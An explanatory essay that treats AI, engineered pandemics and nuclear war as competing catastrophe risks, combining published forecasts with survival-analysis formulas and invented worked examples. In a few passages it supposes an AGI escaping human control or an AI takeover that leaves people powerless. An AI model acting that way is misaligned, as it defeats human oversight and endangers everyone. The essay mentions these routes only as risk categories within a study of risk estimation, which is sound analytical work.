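# How advanced AI changes the risks of biological, nuclear and AI catastrophe, treated as competing risks

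## The three hazards and what it means for them to compete

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can raise or lower the chance of a global catastrophe. Most of the worry concerns epidemics started by people, nuclear war, and disasters caused by AI systems themselves. No single example is enough to judge the overall effect. A model that helps researchers design vaccines might also help someone build a pathogen, and software that improves early warning of a missile attack might also raise a false alarm.

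The hazards also compete in the sense used in medical statistics, where causes of death are called competing risks because a patient who dies of one cannot later die of another. A drug that prevents heart attacks will therefore raise the number of cancer deaths, even if it has no effect on tumours, because more patients live long enough to develop cancer. Similarly, a catastrophe that ends humanity rules out any later one. If AI made nuclear extinction less likely, humanity would be more likely to survive long enough to face an engineered plague or an AI that nobody can control. Any estimate of how AI changes the total risk therefore has to consider the hazards together.

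### What counts as each hazard

The biological hazard covers epidemics caused by the deliberate release of a pathogen or its escape from a laboratory, but not natural outbreaks. In practice, investigators often cannot determine where a disease came from. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting project that handles this uncertainty by having a panel of experts estimate the probability of a laboratory escape. An outbreak with a 30% chance of such an origin counts as 0.3 of an event.

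Nuclear war means the use of nuclear weapons by one state against another, including a launch by mistake. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, describes conflicts ranging from those confined to space, which might kill almost nobody directly, to all-out exchanges between superpowers, which would kill hundreds of millions at once.

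The AI hazard is harder to define. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, describes three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe. AI could make wars more destructive or contribute to military escalation. It could advance fields such as bioscience faster than people learn to govern them. Or people could lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with superhuman ability to think and plan. Loss of control makes AI a hazard in its own right, while warfare and faster bioscience change the nuclear and biological hazards. Deaths from a terrorist's AI-assisted pathogen therefore count under the biological hazard.

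The hazards still overlap. Willis and colleagues observe that AI, unlike an asteroid or a bomb, has no physical effect of its own, and they treat it mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. An AI system out of human control would need some means of doing harm, and forecasters who discuss the question include bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the possibilities. Classifying such an event as an AI catastrophe rather than a biological or nuclear one therefore changes the figures for two hazards.

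### How severe, and what that cuts off

Writers use "catastrophe" for events that differ in size by a factor of several hundred. A common low threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues point out that the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars have already passed it. Forecasters usually use a much higher threshold of more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people.

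The collapse of civilisation is the next level of severity above mass death. Willis and colleagues take it to mean a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with large-scale death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. They express low confidence on some questions, including whether survivors would recover.

The most severe outcome is extinction, which forecasters often define as a world population below 5,000. Philosophers also use a broader category, existential catastrophe, which Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This can happen through extinction, but also through a permanent totalitarian regime. Extinction is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, however. Humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, and Greaves uses this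 in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* to show that extinction alone cannot serve as the definition.

Only extinction rules out every other catastrophe for good, though a permanent collapse comes close. Whether a less severe catastrophe prevents another depends on which hazard would have come next. A large nuclear war could halt AI development for years while billions of people survived, because frontier AI needs chip factories, data centres and a great deal of electricity, and industry may be more vulnerable to nuclear attack than people are. Willis and colleagues cite calculations from the mid-1960s by the American defence analyst Alain Enthoven, in which a strike that destroyed a quarter of the Soviet population would also destroy half of Soviet industry. A war that did this would be a competing event for the AI hazard, at least until someone rebuilt the factories, but not for the biological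 hazard, since stocks of pathogens can outlast the state that kept them. Willis and colleagues raise the possibility of a collapse that leaves the survivors in possession of pathogens or nuclear materials.

A catastrophe that kills many people without causing collapse does not rule out a later one. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, on the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, yet people built atomic bombs within thirty years. But a smaller catastrophe does change the odds of the next one. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expects it to severely damage the world's ability to respond to other threats. A deadly laboratory escape, on the other hand, might frighten governments into adopting rules that prevent a worse one. A model needs to separate this dependence between hazards from competition, because competition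 always lowers the chance of the later event, while dependence can raise it.

### Compared with what?

A claim that AI raises or lowers a risk compares two scenarios, and authors often leave one of them unstated. "Deploying advanced AI" means putting systems more capable than existing ones into wide use. The alternative to deployment could be any of several things.

One baseline is a world that keeps today's AI systems and deploys nothing stronger. Compared with that world, almost all the hazard from future AI counts as a harm from further deployment, and every future vaccine or outbreak detector that depends on better AI counts as a benefit lost by stopping.

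Slower deployment is a different comparison, since the same systems arrive later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes a trade-off in which each year of delay gives researchers another year to make AI safe, but also leaves humanity facing the other hazards for another year without a safe superintelligence to help. A single company that holds back does not slow deployment worldwide if its rivals carry on.

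AI can also be deployed with safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests or restricted access to the most sensitive tools. A biology model might raise the biological hazard if its developer released it to everyone and lower it if only vaccine researchers could use it. Two people can agree on every fact about that model and still disagree about whether "AI" makes epidemics more likely, because one is thinking of the open release and the other of the restricted one.

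### The published baselines

In the best-known estimates, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the century to 2120 at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and about 1 in 6 from all causes together. These are one philosopher's considered judgements, not based on a statistical model.

The largest organised attempt to do better is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Because predictions about 2100 couldn't be checked in 2022, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, and also gave prizes for good written arguments.

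Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the superforecasters' medians with Ord's figures. The table also includes the medians of experts in each field, which come from Hadshar for AI, Williams for pathogens, and Willis and colleagues for nuclear war.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: over 10% dead, by 2100 | Experts: over 10% dead, by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
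|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The groups disagree about the order of the hazards as well as their size. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters gave nuclear war seven times the extinction risk of engineered pathogens. This disagreement affects how we judge AI, because a technology that halves one hazard and doubles another could lower the total risk under one set of baseline estimates and raise it under the other.

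The biological row has the weakest evidence. The institute asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in surveys, without written reasons, because its funders feared that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. Seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Competition between the hazards matters little when the total risk of extinction is low. If extinction has a 1% chance this century, at most one future in a hundred ends early, so the other hazards have almost as much time to occur. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, the effect is no longer negligible.

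It is still unclear whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may have raised the experts' median estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The two groups have been about equally accurate so far, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check of 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed to a separate survey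 of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude.

Congress asked in 2022 for an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, and Willis and colleagues at RAND chose not to build it around probabilities, because the evidence was too thin and the hazards too unlike one another. They do collect other people's estimates of nuclear risk, which range from negligible to above 80% for this century. The mathematician Martin Hellman, for example, put the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. (Their table misstates two figures from the original sources. Ord's nuclear figure is 0.1%, not the 0.01% they print, and the superforecasters' figure for nuclear catastrophe by 2050 is 1.83%, not 0.83%.) They found no compelling evidence that AI could disempower humanity within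 30 years, but this is weak reassurance, because they made that judgement in 2024 and also wrote that little evidence of any kind existed.

AI researchers give higher estimates in surveys. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### Why AI's effect cannot simply go on top

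Treating a row of that table as the risk without AI, then multiplying it by an estimate of how much AI raises that risk, could count AI's effect twice. The tournament asked for what Williams calls all-things-considered estimates, so each forecaster had to guess which technologies would arrive and which policies governments would adopt. Most teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to synthesise or alter, so the biological figure may already include some of AI's effect.

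For example, suppose a forecaster believes that an engineered pandemic has a 0.6% chance this century without stronger AI, that stronger AI would double the risk, and that stronger AI has a 50% chance of arriving. The forecaster will report 0.9%, the average of 0.6% and 1.2%. An analyst who mistakes the 0.9% for the risk without stronger AI and doubles it gets 1.8%, which is 50% higher than the forecaster's own 1.2% for a world with stronger AI. The analyst's estimate can also be too low, if forecasters had counted on AI to improve medicine and defence.

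The tournament shows this averaging directly. In a survey after it ended, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, and it rose to 1% on the assumption of AGI. A 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, with almost no danger otherwise, would give the lower figure. Medians do not combine that exactly, and the follow-up question did not define extinction, but much of the low original estimate evidently came from doubt that AGI would arrive in time. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For a reader who now expects AGI sooner than the forecasters did, the 1% figure is the better starting point.

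McAleese notes that Ord's 10% estimate already allows for serious efforts to make AI safe, and infers that the risk without them would be far higher. McAleese's own rough guess of the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 was 50%. Subtracting the benefit of safety research from Ord's estimate would therefore count that research twice.

Differing definitions also make the estimates hard to compare. An AI takeover that left millions of people alive but permanently powerless would count towards Ord's 10% but not towards the superforecasters' 0.38%. Thresholds matter within a single group too. The superforecasters' median probability that an engineered pathogen kills at least 1% of humanity within five years is 4%, but it falls to 0.8% for at least 10% of humanity and 0.01% for extinction. Even estimates that share a definition do not sum to the overall risk. The superforecasters' extinction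 medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters total less than 0.5%, yet their median for extinction from all causes is 1%, partly because medians from separate questions need not sum and perhaps because they left room for unlisted causes.

A usable baseline would state which AI capabilities and policies it assumes. Williams recommends that future tournaments ask for forecasts conditional on policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did this for human-caused epidemics in 2025, with separate forecasts for different levels of AI capability and for worlds with and without safeguards.

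## Adding up hazards when the first catastrophe cuts off the others

Published forecasts usually give the probability of a catastrophe by some date, such as the superforecasters' 4% chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Several such figures are easier to combine as hazards, where a hazard is the probability per year of an event, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of about 0.05% a year would produce that 4% over the 78 years from 2022.

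### From yearly hazards to probabilities

Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added up over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on the pace of AI, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard of catastrophe. Over a year the cumulative hazard is 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is only about 11%, because a catastrophe in one month rules out another in a later month. In general, a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The two are almost equal when H is small, but the gap widens as H grows, and a 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

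Now suppose that several kinds of catastrophe threaten at once, and that each is final, as extinction is. Write λ_k(t) for the hazard of kind k at time t in a world where every other kind can still strike. Statisticians call this the cause-specific hazard. The probability that humanity reaches time t without any catastrophe is its survival:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ Σλ(u) du)

Here Σλ(u) is the sum of all the cause-specific hazards at time u, the integral adds up that sum from now (time 0) to time t, and exp(−H) means e^(−H). The probability that some catastrophe happens by time t is 1 − S(t).

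The cumulative incidence of kind k is the probability that it happens by time t and is the first to happen:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ_k(u) S(u) du

For kind k to come first around time u, humanity must reach u intact, which has probability S(u), and k must then occur in the next short interval du, which has probability λ_k(u) du. The integral adds up the product of these probabilities over all times until t. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen, 2020) gives both formulas and points out that the incidence of k depends on every hazard, because they all enter S. A change that raises λ_k therefore does not always raise F_k.

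When the hazards are constant the integral has a simple solution:

F_k(t) = (λ_k / Σλ) × (1 − S(t))

Each cause's share of the total probability of catastrophe is proportional to its hazard. These formulas hold even if the hazards are not independent. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics share a cause, such as hostility between great powers, that changes only the values of λ.

Forecasters sometimes estimate the ratio λ_k / Σλ directly. The *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, includes the question of whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. The forecast from 468 people is 25%. The forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* collected separate Metaculus forecasts for each hazard in September 2023. These were 6.16% for AI and 12.7% for all the listed causes added together, so AI's share would be nearly half. Different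 people answered each question, at different times, so neither figure deserves much weight. Even an accurate share would leave the size of the total risk unknown.

### Cumulative incidence and net risk

Net risk is the probability that catastrophe k would happen by time t if all the others were removed. If removing them left k's hazard λ_k unchanged, the net risk would be 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ_k(u) du), which depends only on that hazard. This is always at least as large as the cumulative incidence, because no other catastrophe can happen first.

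The risk of one catastrophe in a world without another depends on how the other was removed. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, describe an imaginary world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy had prevented those deaths, people would die of heart disease at the same rate as before. If everyone had given up smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. The same is true of the risk from AI in a world without nuclear war. A treaty that ended the rivalry between nuclear powers might also slow their race to build AI, whereas a perfect missile shield might not.

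Humanity can go extinct only once, so a published forecast of extinction from one cause is a cumulative incidence. But more than one catastrophe can meet the lower threshold of killing 10% of humanity. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* notes that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count, because the questions cover any catastrophe by 2100, not only the first. Adding the forecasts therefore counts futures with both catastrophes twice. The error is small at these probabilities. The September 2023 forecasts sum to 12.7%, while the chance of at least one catastrophe is 12.2% if the risks are treated as independent.

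### A worked example over fifty years

The numbers below are invented, and higher than most forecasts, so that the effects are easy to see. The example assumes that every catastrophe is final and every hazard is constant over time. The hazard multiplier is the hazard with AI deployed divided by the same hazard without it.

| Catastrophe | Yearly hazard without AI | Yearly hazard with AI | Hazard multiplier | 50-year incidence without AI | 50-year incidence with AI |
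|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2 | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Nuclear | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.75 | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| AI | 0 | 0.5% | none | 0 | 18.8% |
| Any | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2 | 25.9% | 45.1% |

Without AI, the hazards sum to 0.6% a year, or a cumulative hazard of 0.30 over 50 years. The probability of survival is e^(−0.30), about 74.1%, which leaves a 25.9% chance of catastrophe. The biological hazard is a third of the total, so it accounts for a third of the 25.9%. With AI, the cumulative hazard is 0.60 and the chance of catastrophe is 45.1%, of which AI accounts for five twelfths. The AI row has no multiplier because AI's hazard is zero in the case without AI and dividing by zero is undefined, so AI's own hazard has to be added instead.

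Adding the net risks here overstates the total risk. With AI deployed, the net risks are 18.1% for a biological catastrophe, 13.9% for nuclear war and 22.1% for an AI catastrophe. These add up to 54.2%, but the true total is 45.1%.

The nuclear row looks like good news, and part of it is. AI cut the nuclear hazard by a quarter, and that change alone would have brought the nuclear incidence down from 17.3% to 13.3%. The remaining two points, from 13.3% to 11.3%, come from futures in which a pandemic or an AI catastrophe happened before the nuclear war could. (Making the changes in the opposite order splits the six points a little differently, so the division is only a rough guide.)

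### How a more dangerous world can look safer

Suppose instead that AI leaves the biological and nuclear hazards unchanged at 0.2% and 0.4% a year and adds an AI hazard of 2% a year. The 50-year incidence of nuclear war still falls from 17.3% to 11.2%, almost the same fall as before, and the biological incidence falls from 8.6% to 5.6%. Both fall only because an AI catastrophe tends to come first, even though AI does nothing to prevent the other two. The chance of some catastrophe within 50 years is now 72.7%.

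Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, give an extreme example of the same logic. If a drug for prostate cancer instantly killed every patient through heart disease, nobody who took it would die of prostate cancer, and a comparison of prostate cancer deaths would show the drug to be protective. They also reanalyse a real trial of high-dose oestrogen, in which 26 of the 125 treated patients died of prostate cancer, compared with 35 of the 127 on placebo. Other causes killed 63 treated patients and 54 on placebo, so each group lost 89 patients altogether. The trial was too small to establish either difference, but someone who saw only the cancer deaths would have formed a much more favourable view of the drug. Young and colleagues recommend reporting the effect on the competing event as well. For AI, that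 means reporting any fall in nuclear incidence together with the change in the other two hazards and in the total.

The illusion can also make a success look like a failure. If safety research cut AI's hazard in the harsher example from 2% to 0.5% a year, the total risk over 50 years would fall from 72.7% to 42.3%. But nuclear and biological catastrophes would become more likely, with the nuclear incidence rising from 11.2% to 15.4% and the biological incidence from 5.6% to 7.7%, because more futures would last long enough to reach those dangers.

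Koller and colleagues give a medical example in which the treatment also lowers the hazard from competing causes. In their hypothetical trial, patients on placebo face a hazard of 1 from the disease and 0.5 from everything else, so a third of them eventually die of something else. The treatment cuts the disease hazard by 40% and the other hazard by 20%, to 0.6 and 0.4. As a result, 40% of treated patients eventually die of something else, even though the treatment makes such a death less likely in any given year for a patient who is still alive. A policy that reduced the AI hazard a great deal and the nuclear hazard a little could raise the nuclear incidence in the same way.

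Medical researchers often report another quantity, the subdistribution hazard, which the statisticians Fine and Gray built into a widely used model in 1999. It is the rate at which an event happens among everyone who has not yet had that event, including people who have already died of something else. Applied to catastrophes, it would count worlds that AI had already destroyed as still at risk of nuclear war. Putter and colleagues show that it equals the cause-specific hazard multiplied by S(t)/(1 − F_k(t)), the fraction of that group that is still intact. In the harsher example, that fraction after 50 years is 90% without AI and 31% with it. The subdistribution hazard of nuclear war is therefore about two thirds lower with AI, even though the yearly danger to a surviving world is 0.4% in both cases. Paul Allison, in a post for the training firm Statistical Horizons, produced the same false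 benefit in a simulation of 10,000 cases, where a variable that raised only the risk of event B appeared, with high statistical significance, to lower the risk of event A. When he modeled cause-specific hazards instead, the variable correctly showed almost no effect on event A. The subdistribution hazard is useful for predicting how many patients will die of a single cause, but it works poorly when every cause matters, because separate Fine–Gray models for each cause can give probabilities that sum to more than 100%. In *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models*, Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024) cite hospital data in which this happened for 5% of patients, and they recommend cause-specific hazards instead.

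### A test for the total risk

With constant hazards, the probability of some catastrophe by time t is 1 − exp(−tΣλ). This rises whenever Σλ rises, whatever t is, so comparing the two worlds only takes a comparison of their summed hazards. Let λ_bio and λ_nuc be the biological and nuclear hazards without AI, m_bio and m_nuc their hazard multipliers, and λ_AI the hazard from AI itself. Deployment lowers the total risk exactly when

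m_bio λ_bio + m_nuc λ_nuc + λ_AI < λ_bio + λ_nuc

Moving terms across gives a more convenient form:

(1 − m_bio) λ_bio + (1 − m_nuc) λ_nuc > λ_AI

The left side is the net reduction in the biological and nuclear hazards. If AI raises one of these hazards, its multiplier is above 1 and its term is negative. Deploying AI therefore lowers the total hazard only if the net reduction exceeds AI's own hazard.

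In the original example, AI raises the total hazard by 0.6 percentage points a year. It cuts the nuclear hazard by 0.1 points, but adds 0.2 to the biological hazard and 0.5 of its own. Even if AI eliminated the risk of nuclear war, it would remove only 0.4 points while adding 0.7. The multipliers alone can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total, because the effect of each one depends on the size of the hazard it applies to. Halving a hazard of 0.4% a year removes 0.2 points, but halving a hazard of 0.01% removes only 0.005.

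Deploying AI fails the test whenever its own hazard is greater than the biological and nuclear hazards combined, because even eliminating both would remove less hazard than AI adds. AI's hazard is that large on all the published estimates for extinction, and on Ord's for existential catastrophe. The figure for AI is about twice that for nuclear war and engineered pathogens combined on the expert medians, three times on Ord's estimates, and four and a half times on the superforecasters' medians.

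Two assumptions make that result less decisive. The nuclear and biological figures may already assume that AI lowers those hazards somewhat, so the hazards in a world without AI could be higher, though they would have to be higher by those same factors to reverse the result. The choice of baseline probably matters more. If rivals will keep developing AI regardless, or the choice is only between fast and slow deployment, some AI hazard belongs on both sides of the inequality, and λ_AI should be only the difference in AI hazard between the options.

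The net effect of AI also depends on the severity of the catastrophe. On the superforecasters' medians for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, an AI that cut the biological and nuclear hazards by about 44% each would leave the total risk of such a catastrophe unchanged. The same technology could therefore reduce the chance of a catastrophe on that scale while raising the chance of extinction.

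### When hazards vary over time

Few people who model AI risk expect the hazard to stay constant. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the extinction hazard to economic growth driven by AI. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by a steady amount each year, without limit. In another, it levels off. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) places three quarters of the hazard in the second half of capability development. Gan separates the danger of operating the current model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the capability gain, not its speed.

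The general formulas for S and F_k still hold, but the constant-hazard shortcut does not, because a cause's share of the total hazard may now differ from year to year. For the same cumulative hazard, a cause is more likely to produce the first catastrophe if its hazard falls earlier. The table shows this for the original example, with biological and nuclear hazards of 0.4% and 0.3% a year. It compares three invented schedules for AI's hazard, each with a cumulative hazard of 0.25 over 50 years.

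| AI's yearly hazard | Biological incidence | Nuclear incidence | AI incidence | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% for ten years, then zero | 13.6% | 10.2% | 21.4% | 45.1% |
| 0.5% throughout | 15.0% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 45.1% |
| Rising steadily from zero to 1% | 15.7% | 11.8% | 17.7% | 45.1% |

The total is the same in every row, apart from occasional rounding differences of a tenth of a point, because it depends only on the cumulative hazard at the end of the period. The test for total risk therefore still applies in a modified form. Deployment lowers the total risk up to a given date if the sum of the cumulative hazards to that date is smaller with AI than without it. Hazard multipliers can change from year to year, so the sum has to use each year's value.

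Whether AI raises or lowers the total risk can depend on the period considered. Suppose that deployment raises the total hazard from 0.6% to 1.6% a year for a decade, while defences are weak, and then lowers it to 0.2% for good. After 25 years, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 17.3% with AI and 13.9% without. The two chances are equal at 35 years, and by 50 years the chance is lower with AI, at 21.3% compared with 25.9%. A one-off risk, such as that of first switching on a system far more capable than people, is added to the cumulative hazard all at once. A 5% chance of disaster adds about 0.051, as much as eight and a half years of the 0.6% annual hazard without AI.

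## What data can and cannot show about AI's effect on each hazard

The examples so far used invented hazards with known values for every quantity. We have less evidence about real hazards, and collecting more would not always help. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Even an experiment on thousands of copies of the world, with a coin toss deciding whether each copy deploys advanced AI, would leave some of AI's effects unknown. In reality, we have only one world, with no control group and no final catastrophe in its history.

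### Total, direct and separable effects

AI's total effect on nuclear war is the change it makes to the cumulative incidence by every route, including by causing another catastrophe first. In the harsher example from the last section, AI does not change the nuclear hazard, but it lowers the cumulative incidence of nuclear war over 50 years by 6.1 percentage points. The controlled direct effect is the change AI would make if something prevented all the competing catastrophes. In this example it is zero, because the net risk of nuclear war is 18.1% with or without AI.

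The imagined experiment would identify the total effect without further assumptions because, as Young and colleagues explain, a randomised trial that loses track of nobody does so by design. The analyst only has to count the nuclear wars in each group and subtract. The total effects on separate final catastrophes also add up to the effect on the risk of any catastrophe. In the milder example, where AI's own hazard is 0.5% a year, the effects are +6.4 percentage points for biological catastrophe, −6.0 for nuclear war and +18.8 for AI catastrophe, which add up to +19.2. Someone who only wants to know whether AI makes the world safer overall therefore doesn't need direct effects.

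Direct effects matter when the question is whether a particular use of AI works. A government that installs AI in its missile-warning centre wants to know whether the software itself prevents wars, not whether wars are rarer because a pandemic tends to come first. Randomising AI is not enough to identify this controlled direct effect. Young and colleagues show that identifying it also requires worlds struck by a competing catastrophe to have been no more prone to nuclear war than otherwise similar worlds that escaped. Hostility between great powers could easily violate this condition, since it might raise several hazards at once. Randomising AI would not solve this problem because it does not determine which worlds have pandemics.

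Two further conditions concern the competing catastrophes. Every kind of world needs some chance of escaping them, or no worlds of that kind would survive to provide data. Analysts also have to specify how they would prevent the catastrophes. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for deaths in general, since no treatment prevents them all. It's no clearer what would prevent every AI catastrophe while leaving the rest of the world unchanged.

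*Separable effects for causal inference in the presence of competing events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2020) avoids this difficulty by splitting the treatment into components instead of removing the competing event. Its example is diethylstilbestrol, the oestrogen in the prostate cancer trial described earlier. Doctors think the drug reduces cancer deaths by suppressing testosterone and increases heart disease deaths by promoting clotting. Surgical castration also stops testosterone production but does not add the heart risk, so it comes close to the testosterone component alone. The separable direct effect is the effect of the testosterone component on cancer deaths when the clotting component is held fixed. The separable indirect effect is the effect of the clotting component on cancer deaths, which occurs only because some patients die of heart disease before they can die of cancer.

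AI policy can be split in a similar way. In the milder example, the nuclear component might be better warning software, and the other component might be biology models and highly autonomous agents. Four points of the six-point fall in the incidence of nuclear war are then the separable direct effect of the warning software. The other two are the separable indirect effect of the biology models and agents, and they are not a benefit, because they come from other catastrophes happening first.

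To estimate these effects from worlds that deployed either everything or nothing, an analyst has to assume that, among worlds with no catastrophe so far, the warning software does not change the biological or AI hazard, and the biology models and agents do not change the nuclear one. An unmeasured cause of both kinds of catastrophe would also bias the estimates, as unrecorded smoking would in the cancer trial. A further experiment with four groups (the warning software alone, the biology models and agents alone, both, and neither) could check these assumptions, unlike those behind the controlled direct effect.

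Some treatments have effects that are hard to separate. Statins seem to prevent heart deaths by lowering cholesterol, and if they prevent dementia, they probably do so in the same way. Stensrud and colleagues can separate the two effects only by imagining a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. A general-purpose AI model seems more like a statin than like diethylstilbestrol, because the same skill at planning and science might help a vaccine laboratory, an attacker or an AI that has escaped control. The effects of specialised warning software are easier to separate, because a government can install it without releasing anything else.

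Even specialised software could affect several hazards through a shared cause. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intensive treatment for high blood pressure, where the event of interest is kidney injury and the competing event is death. The treatment changes blood pressure, which influences both events. The effect of each drug component is still meaningful, but it may no longer divide neatly into a direct and an indirect part. Rivalry between nuclear powers could similarly affect both the risk of nuclear war and the race to build AI. If reliable warning systems calmed that rivalry and slowed the race, a government could still decide whether to install them by comparing worlds with and without them, but the comparison would no longer isolate their direct effect on nuclear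 war.

### Why a ratio of hazards can mislead

The ratio of the hazard in worlds with AI to the hazard in worlds without it does not, in general, measure AI's causal effect. This is true even in a perfect randomised experiment, because after the first year the ratio compares different sets of surviving worlds.

Suppose half of all worlds are fragile, with a nuclear hazard of 4% a year, and the other half are robust, with a hazard of 0.1%. AI doubles the hazard in every world, and there are no other catastrophes. At the start, the average hazard is 2.05% without AI and 4.1% with it, the correct ratio of 2. After 50 years, about 14% of fragile worlds survive without AI and fewer than 2% survive with it. Nearly all the surviving worlds with AI are therefore robust, and their average hazard is 0.35%, compared with 0.59% without AI. An analyst who looked only at that year would find a ratio of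 0.6 and wrongly conclude that AI cuts the hazard by 40%.

Cumulative risks avoid this problem. By year 50, nuclear war has occurred in 54% of the worlds with AI and 46% of those without. Young and colleagues therefore define causal effects as differences between risks by a given date. A hazard multiplier can still describe a causal effect in a model, where the modeller sets it for a given kind of world, but a hazard ratio observed among survivors may not be the right value for it.

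Hazards remain useful for description. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* defends them against their critics and shows that a statistician can estimate a cause-specific hazard by treating each competing event as the end of observation. It adds that this estimate does not show what would have happened without the competing event.

### What the first catastrophe leaves unknown

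Suppose each world has a date on which a biological catastrophe would strike and another on which nuclear war would, if nothing else came first. Observers learn only the earlier date and which catastrophe it was. David Cox noticed in 1959 that this creates a problem, and Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that for any dependence between the two dates, some pair of independent dates would produce exactly the same records. No amount of data on first catastrophes can therefore show whether worlds prone to one catastrophe are also prone to the other.

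In 1991 Martin Crowder showed that the dependence between the dates remains unknown even when the complete distribution of each date is known separately. He called this an "identifiability crisis" (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2012, *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*).

Suppose that over a fixed period, a biological catastrophe ends 20 of 100 worlds, nuclear war ends another 20, and 60 survive. The net risk of a biological catastrophe is its probability in a world without nuclear war. That risk is 20% if none of the 20 worlds lost to nuclear war would have had a biological catastrophe later in the period, and 40% if all of them would have. The records are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. These limits are Peterson's bounds, published in 1976. The net risk is at least the catastrophe's own cumulative incidence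 and at most the probability of any catastrophe. If the two hazards are independent, constant and equal, the net risk is 22.5%, since each hazard alone would then spare √0.6, or 77.5%, of the worlds.

The bounds are wide for published estimates too. Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and the risk from all causes at 1 in 6. If the first figure is a cumulative incidence, the net risk from engineered pandemics, with the other catastrophes removed, could be anywhere from 3.3% to 16.7%. It could be below 3.3% if whatever removed the other catastrophes also closed bioweapons programmes.

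Because net risks are uncertain, AI's controlled direct effect is uncertain too. Suppose that in another 100 worlds, all with AI, a biological catastrophe comes first in 25 and nuclear war in 10. The total effect of AI is to raise the risk of biological catastrophe by five percentage points. But the net risk is between 25% and 35% with AI and between 20% and 40% without it, so the controlled direct effect could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 15. If the hazards are independent and constant over the period, the effect is a rise of about four points. The data cannot show whether those assumptions hold, and without them the data cannot show whether AI would raise or lower the risk of biological catastrophe if nuclear war were prevented.

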